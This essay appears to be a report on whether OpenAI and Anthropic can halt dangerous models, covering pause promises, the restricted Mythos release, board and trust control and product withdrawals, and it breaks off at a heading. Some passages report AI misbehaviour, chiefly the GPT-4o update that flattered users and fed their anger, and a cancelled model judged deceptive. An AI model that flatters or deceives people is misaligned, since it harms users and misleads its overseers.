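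Political pressure gave OpenAI a more plausible motive. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,000 technology workers asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders urged the companies to pause, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. Members of Congress were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. By September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. News of the cancellation broke one day before Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI. The cancellation put OpenAI in a better position to argue there that it could be trusted to regulate itself.

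Leaders who halt a dangerous model partly to please politicians or keep their researchers have still halted it. But these motives make the stops less reliable, because OpenAI might act differently once politicians lose interest, or if it had a serious problem that nobody outside the company knew about.

The events of 2026 show that OpenAI's executives can interrupt expensive work when they have strong evidence and their safety staff agree. They did so while shareholders were complaining about growth and Anthropic kept going. This is more than the company's board managed in 2023, and it goes against the idea that commercial pressure makes any stop impossible.

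But nobody powerful is known to have opposed these stops, and they barely affected the company's sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called commercial pressure "the real test" of OpenAI's rules, and so far OpenAI has faced that test for only a few weeks at a time. At its second-quarter rate of loss, OpenAI would need nearly $50 billion from investors to get through a year-long halt, and it would have to raise that money while its best new model stayed off the market.

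## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause, its limited release of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon

In 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish rules for when it would pause. In February 2026, it withdrew its promise to do so. That spring it kept a new model from the public and refused to let the US military use Claude in two ways, though its safety policy required neither decision. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic kept training its most capable models.

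### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

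Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, outside experts had to spend dozens of hours testing it for each danger without getting seriously harmful help from it.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the ability threshold that concerned it. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff had to lock down its weights at once, and the chief executive and other senior people would consider deleting them.

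Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Training would stop during a pause, but customers would keep the models they already had.

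The promise had limits from the start. The board could change the policy after consulting Anthropic's trust, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened this exception in the policy's second version, from October 2024, with a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Few people outside the company seem to have noticed the footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct the impression that its promise was binding.

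### Level 3 and the thresholds beyond it

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It did not need to pause because its engineers had built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In announcing its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) says the old policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that it could put them in place at reasonable cost.

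That same month, though, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet. According to its log of policy versions, it amended a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have been sensible, since skilled employees with authorised access are extremely hard to guard against, but Anthropic made it just as it needed to meet the standard.

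The next levels would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic had not defined most of their safeguards, but it expected to need protection against governments' best hackers. In a report that Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of such security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to wait for that protection might have had to wait for years.

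Anthropic was also finding it harder to tell whether its models had reached a threshold. One threshold in its 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

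### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

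Anthropic kept its level 3 protections but moved security against state-backed thieves to the industry list. It also dropped the threshold about junior researchers, which Opus 4.6 had come uncomfortably close to reaching. It kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is already containing the risk, it will delay until its own protection is as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with at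 least one careless competitor.

Anthropic has replaced the general promise with a published list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The decision is now up to its leaders, and a worried employee can no longer cite a rule in the policy to argue for a pause.

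According to Slashdot's summary of an article in TIME, Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If one company paused to build safeguards and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

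OpenAI's August pause gives this argument some support, since Anthropic kept going. But OpenAI lost only a few weeks, and when it released Astra it had more customers than it could serve. A leading company can evidently pause briefly without losing its place. The argument is much stronger for a pause of several years, which is roughly what the old policy might have required at its higher levels. Anthropic could have addressed that problem with a narrower promise, such as to stop for up to three months whenever a test gave a warning, and to publish its reasons if it then continued without the safeguards.

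Anthropic also assumes that its presence among the leading companies makes the others safer. Its example has influenced them before, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But its example could now make other companies less safe. Williams and Freund fear that they will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

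They still came to view the change fairly favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that keeping an empty promise would have been worse than admitting it was empty. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to stop.

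That last point is a good objection to the old promise, but it applies to every promise to stop that a company enforces on itself. Anthropic could have removed much of the temptation by giving outside testers the authority to declare a threshold crossed, but itchose to remove the consequence of crossing one. Williams and Freund acknowledge that this has a drawback, because a company that stopped selling or building something would alarm the public and politicians far more than one that published a report calling the risk too high and carried on.

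Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In their view, a promise was never a constraint if the company dropped it as soon as it began to limit what the company could do.

The timing supports the critics. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless competitors went ahead, "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise just as its tests were becoming inconclusive. However, in 2025 the promise gave engineers a deadline for building the level 3 safeguards, which were within reach, and the work would probably have gone more slowly without it. But the promise could not force the leaders to accept a long and expensive stop, because they could rewrite it.

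### Mythos for a selected few

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it withdrew the promise, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

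The danger was well documented. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the flaw. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's announcement of the project's expansion.

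Anthropic did not say who had made the decision, but Amodei presumably approved it. Neither version of the policy would have required it. Williams and Freund point out that hacking had never been a formal threshold in the policy, only something Anthropic was assessing, and that version 3.0 no longer mentioned it.

The revenue Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate. It did not sell its best model to the public, and it offered the partners up to $100 million in free use, little more than half a day's revenue at the rate it reached that autumn. After the free period, partners were to pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic charges less than a third of those prices for the latest Mythos. The older Claude models stayed on sale throughout, and Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter far exceeded OpenAI's, although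 Mythos was not on sale to the public for most of that quarter. Holding back one product is easier for leaders when the rest of the business is booming than when they have nothing else to sell.

The restriction may even have helped sales. *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who suspected Anthropic of emphasising the danger to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology, though the article itself calls the restricted release reasonable. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, but the software flaws were real and maintainers had to fix them.

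Competitors kept building similar models. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and four months after its announcement the company behind Astra, OpenAI, warned that the model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. But OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's limited release. In September, both gave vetted security experts access to their new models' strongest hacking abilities before, or instead of, the public. The government also contributed to this by asking OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

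### How access widened

In early June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable has safeguards that block help with hacking and with sensitive biology. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

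Either the safeguards had improved quickly or Anthropic had become less demanding. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Fortune reported that two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of security organisations. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June without forcing Anthropic to abandon the public version.

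Anthropic has kept the two-part arrangement since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a new pair of models in September, and in October security professionals became able to apply for three tiers of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore held this class of model back from the public for nine weeks, and has withheld its full hacking abilities for nearly eight months. The second restriction has lasted longer than any of OpenAI's pauses, probably because Anthropic can earn money from the model while the restriction is in force.

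### The refusal to the Pentagon

The dispute with the US Department of Defense had reached a crisis in February, in the same week as the new policy. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

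Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. The department threatened to cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

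Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. The objection has some merit, because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a government. But Anthropic was refusing a sale, and the department could buy from another company.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure intended for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. Altman said the agreement preserved the same two limits, but critics pointed out that it allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI soon added stricter wording on surveillance. Google accepted similar terms in April.

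Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic remained excluded from Defense Department contracts but could work for other agencies while the cases continued.

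Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, mainly by scaring away customers who also worked for the military. Anthropic probably did lose some business, but its second-quarter revenue suggests that most customers stayed. The public reaction also helped, with Claude becoming the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend after Amodei's refusal.

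Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI also sided with Anthropic in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing in their own names. Their support made it harder for the government to portray Anthropic as an eccentric supplier, but it did not stop their employers from signing agreements with the Pentagon. Amodei could refuse these uses of Claude but could not prevent other companies from allowing them with their own models.

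### Why the refusal held and the promise did not

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which would have cost it an unknown amount at some unknown date. In the same week, it accepted a known, immediate loss in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its leaders may have cared more about surveillance and autonomous weapons than about the old thresholds, but the two decisions also differed in ways that would matter at any company.

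Amodei knew exactly what Hegseth was asking for, and anyone could have seen whether Amodei gave in. Under the scaling policy, however, Anthropic's staff had to decide from ambiguous tests whether the condition for a pause had been met. Amodei could also refuse Hegseth without halting the company's work. Anthropic continued training, kept supplying models to other customers, and offered to keep serving the military within its limits. A long training pause would have threatened the business, and competitors would have used the time to overtake Anthropic.

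Amodei's refusal also rested partly on Anthropic's existing contracts, which had never covered the two uses. Hegseth needed Amodei's consent to add them, so Amodei could hold his position by doing nothing. The promise to pause, however, was not an agreement with another party, so Anthropic's board could change it without anyone's permission, and the people it was meant to protect had no right to object.

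Nobody can count in advance on a refusal that leaders choose at the time. Employees who joined Anthropic for its promise to pause could at least plan around a published rule and complain when it changed. Anthropic kept Mythos off the market and refused the two uses the Pentagon wanted because the people in charge in the spring of 2026 chose to. Under the present policy, a different chief executive could have released Mythos and agreed to both uses without breaking any rule on when Anthropic must stop.

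## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders: who could order a stop

Anthropic's seven directors could overrule Amodei on a dangerous model, or replace him. Since the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, two small groups have chosen all seven. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders controls the election of the other three. Public shareholders have almost no say.

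### Who elects the directors

Anthropic created the trust because being a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answer to the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a single special share, which lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no claim on profits.

The trust has room for five trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

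Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

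The founders also hold one special share through their joint company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%. Amodei reportedly owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, so the founders could not have kept control with ordinary shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

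Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that founder control ends once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer could not replace it all at once. The trust would still elect a majority of the directors.

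The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. If it picks a new director for this "designated" seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and the company has used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, to the committee.

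The trust can therefore freely choose only three of the seven directors. It needs the committee's consent or the employees' support to choose the fourth, which gives it a majority.

The trust does not decide which models Anthropic releases. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be right, because the trustees can advise the directors and replace those who ignore them. The trustees also have a direct say when a risk report relies mainly on the danger of competitors' models, but the board can rewrite the scaling policy that gives them this say.

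### If the chief executive wants a release and the board refuses

Suppose tests show that a new Claude model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough, but several directors disagree.

Amodei could release the model unless the board ordered him not to. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on such a release. To give that order, the directors would have to learn about the problem in time, most likely through the board's safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

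The directors could then meet within hours and vote. In late October 2026 the board had six members and one vacancy. loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, while shareholders had elected the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at an investment firm. If the board split along those lines, the vote would be tied and the board would not order a stop. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie himself. If the trust elected a fourth director, its directors could order a stop without the votes of Razavi or either of the Amodeis.

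If the board ordered a stop and Amodei defied it, the directors could dismiss him. The founders could not vote to reinstate him. They could replace the three directors they elect, but those directors might well have sided with him already. Amazon and Google could not vote. Formally, the decision would last as long as the trust supported the directors who made it.

Staff could still force the directors to back down by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did with Microsoft's help in 2023. Some of Amodei's co-founders might leave with him. Anthropic lists his reputation among the risks to its business, according to Nolan, so his dismissal would probably also hurt the share price. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and owns a stake worth about $220 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in KSL's report, so it would have a strong reason to push for a quick settlement.

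### If the board wants a release and the trust objects

Suppose all the directors support the release but the trustees think it reckless. The trustees could warn the directors privately, which might be enough, because the directors know the trustees can remove them. If the warning failed, the trustees would have to change the board's membership.

The trustees could replace three directors on their own authority. If all three new directors opposed the release, the vote would be four to three in favour. The holder of the designated seat would then have the deciding vote, and the trust could not replace that person without the nominating committee or the employees. The employees would in effect be voting on whether Anthropic should hold back its newest model, and many of them own shares that a release would probably make more valuable.

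Employees might vote for caution over money, since Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people within the company share the concern about existential risk. But the trustees would have to explain their objection to thousands of people, and might not be free to describe the dangerous abilities that worried them.

The trust would also need to move much faster than it has so far. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, stepped down in May 2026, and his seat was still empty five months later. A company can finish testing a model and release it in less time. If the trustees dismissed three directors without replacements ready, the founders' three directors could outnumber the other directors left. The trustees could agree in advance on people who would join the board at short notice.

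Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes this was meant to give the trust time to intervene through its directors. The same kind of notice before every release of a model above some danger threshold would help the trustees more than another general right to advise.

Once the board had changed and ordered a stop, neither founders nor investors could reverse the order by an ordinary vote. The employees could make it harder to keep a board majority in favor of the stop, because they might later refuse to let the trust replace a designated director who changed sides.

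### If the founders and the trust disagree

The founders and the trust could also disagree about strategy, for instance whether Anthropic should stop building more capable models for a year. The founders would have the advantage at first. Amodei runs the company, his sister chairs the board, and the founders' share elects three directors. They could keep building more capable models while the trustees looked for new directors.

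The founders cannot remove trustees, and the trust cannot take the founders' three seats. If the trust persuaded all four of its directors, they could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but he could remain a director. The employees could again decide the outcome, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders might also disagree with one another. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. A deadlock over how much revenue to give up for safety would therefore give investors more influence over three board seats.

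The founders also have more money at stake than the trustees. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which were worth about $21 billion at the end of the first week of trading. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial incentive to avoid a stop but would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not need shareholders' votes to stay in office.

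If the founders wanted to stop and the trust did not, Amodei could order the halt himself within a day. The trust's directors would have to overrule or dismiss him to end it, and they would probably hesitate to force a release on the people who know the model best. If the founders and the trust agreed to stop, no investor could vote the halt down. The structure is strongest in that case. It is much better at protecting a halt from shareholders than at forcing an unwilling chief executive to begin one.

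### The charge that the trust is powerless

Critics worried about the trust long before the listing. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust if enough of them agreed, and that Anthropic had not published the threshold. If it was low, a few investors such as Amazon and Google might reach it together.

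The critic's later reading of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more favourable. The trust's special share would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and until then Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers. In the September 2026 charter, loops likewise found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. But loops suspected that the unpublished trust agreement allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. Another unpublished agreement might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

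The exact threshold for changing the trust is hard to give. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated reading of an earlier charter, one route required 85% of the voting power. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the present structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree. But Anthropic wants to keep some flexibility and has planned for a future in which the trust's share no longer exists. The directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions in that case, according to KSL's report.

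The prospectus shows that Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general vote, which largely resolves the worry about big investors. It also confirms that founders and employees can block the trust. That is less alarming than investors being able to block it, since the founders have warned about AI for years and investors mostly want growth. But the trust was also supposed to hold the founders to account, and it is weakest when the staff support them.

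As critics point out, the trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or made Anthropic hold back a model. It may have influenced decisions privately, and its directors may agree with Amodei because he has been careful enough. An untested power can still make executives more cautious, but nobody knows yet whether the trustees would use theirs against a popular chief executive.

### How long Anthropic could afford to stop

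Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to staff, which could explain the difference. Either way, Anthropic was roughly breaking even on its operations.

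Anthropic also has a great deal of cash. Mowshowitz put its reserves before the listing at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale to suppliers. Together, these come to nearly $250 billion, while $70.7 billion of its spending commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could meet that year's commitments three times over without earning anything, and a training pause would leave most of its revenue intact.

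Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months. A halt of several years would be harder to afford, because the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computers and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if its sales keep growing quickly. It also orders computing capacity long before it expects to use it, so a long stop would leave it paying for machines meant for models it was no longer building.

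The suppliers have some leverage too. Seven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in the private sale. AMD has agreed to invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives its chips and puts them to use, so a pause that delayed the chips would also delay the investment. Other contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

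### What Anthropic tells investors about holding back

Anthropic warned investors at length that safety could cost them money. It spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks, including models that take harmful actions "independently and at scale". It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon, which arose from a refusal it had already made, could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld one of the government's designations in September.

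Anthropic promised investors little about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out that Anthropic would slow frontier development alone, which fits the company's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals did not, but it expects other measures to be adopted across the industry. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also says it plans to use its models to build better ones and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

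A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers have vetted, so it may understate what Anthropic's leaders would do in an emergency. They delayed Mythos, and nothing in Mowshowitz's account suggests that they gave up the right to delay a particular model. But an investor who bought shares relying on the prospectus would expect Anthropic to keep pace with its competitors and would be surprised by a long pause.

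### What changes once anyone can buy the shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering. The shares closed at $88.91 that day. Anthropic's leaders can now see within minutes how investors react to a decision. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall after a cancelled release would wipe out $150 billion on paper. Anthropic would then have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money, though it would lose no cash and shareholders would gain no votes. In *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), The Irish Times expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

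Listed companies must publish quarterly accounts and report certain major events promptly. Anthropic could probably still pause a training run for two weeks without announcing it, but a stop that seriously hurt its results would become public within months. The same rules also make it harder to hide an accident, which helps outsiders judge whether a stop is needed.

Shareholders can sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money. A board that cancels a release faces little risk from such a suit if it is honest about the reason. The risk is much greater if directors find a serious danger, conceal it and keep selling, so the threat of lawsuits can favour a stop. Anthropic's long list of warnings gives it some protection, but a general warning that models might cause harm is a weak defence for leaders who knew that a particular model would cause it.

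The listing also lets many more shareholders sue to enforce Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Before it, shareholders needed 2% of the shares to sue, a stake that would now be worth about $30 billion. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 22,500 shares at the first Friday's price. Investors who thought Anthropic was too reckless could pool their shares and sue. They would probably lose against a board that had studied the danger before deciding, but the suit might reveal internal test results.

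The main change for staff is that they can sell shares on the exchange, although newly listed companies usually make employees wait some months first. They will not need a particular chief executive, or a buyer that executive has found, to turn their shares into cash, whereas OpenAI's employees in November 2023 saw their share sale resume only after Altman returned. This removes one reason to revolt against a stop. Being able to sell also makes resigning easier, and employees who have already sold would lose less by moving to a competitor that was still training models.

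## Withdrawing a product that people already use

It would cost Anthropic far more to withdraw its best-selling model than to pause training. As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have voluntarily withdrawn its main revenue-earning model on safety grounds, and customers would have noticed if one had. OpenAI and Google have withdrawn smaller things, with mixed success.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

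In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it agree with users too readily. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff had realized that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new faults.

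Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against its good results. It launched the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

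User approval misled OpenAI twice. In training, the company had started rewarding the model for answers that got a thumbs-up, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in the trial then approved of the resulting model. A product that harms people while pleasing them is especially hard to stop because it does well on all the usual commercial measures.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user trials went well. It seems to have taken this seriously, since it cancelled the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was deceptive.

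### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer accounts. Willison (2025) pointed out that users got no transition period. OpenAI was replacing old models with one it considered better, and did not present the removal as a safety measure.

Users complained that GPT-5 felt "dumber" and asked for GPT-4o back (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers after GPT-5 backlash*, 2025), and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, 2025). On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was again a default option for all paying users, and that Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

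OpenAI had no danger to point to, so it had little reason to resist its customers. Still, it gave in to a minority of subscribers after about a day. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these users wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some of their attachment to the model was probably the emotional reliance that OpenAI had warned about in May.

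OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Since the first attempt, it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 700,000 people if ChatGPT still had the roughly 700 million users it had in August. The share was probably higher among paying subscribers, because OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

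By then OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), presents the lawsuits as a cause of the retirement, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only low usage and better replacements.

A company being sued has good reason not to call its product dangerous, so OpenAI's silence proves little. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company kept selling GPT-4o to software developers. If its leaders had thought the model too dangerous to offer, they would presumably have ended those sales too.

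The retirement upset people again, but this time OpenAI went through with it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

### Gemini's pictures of people

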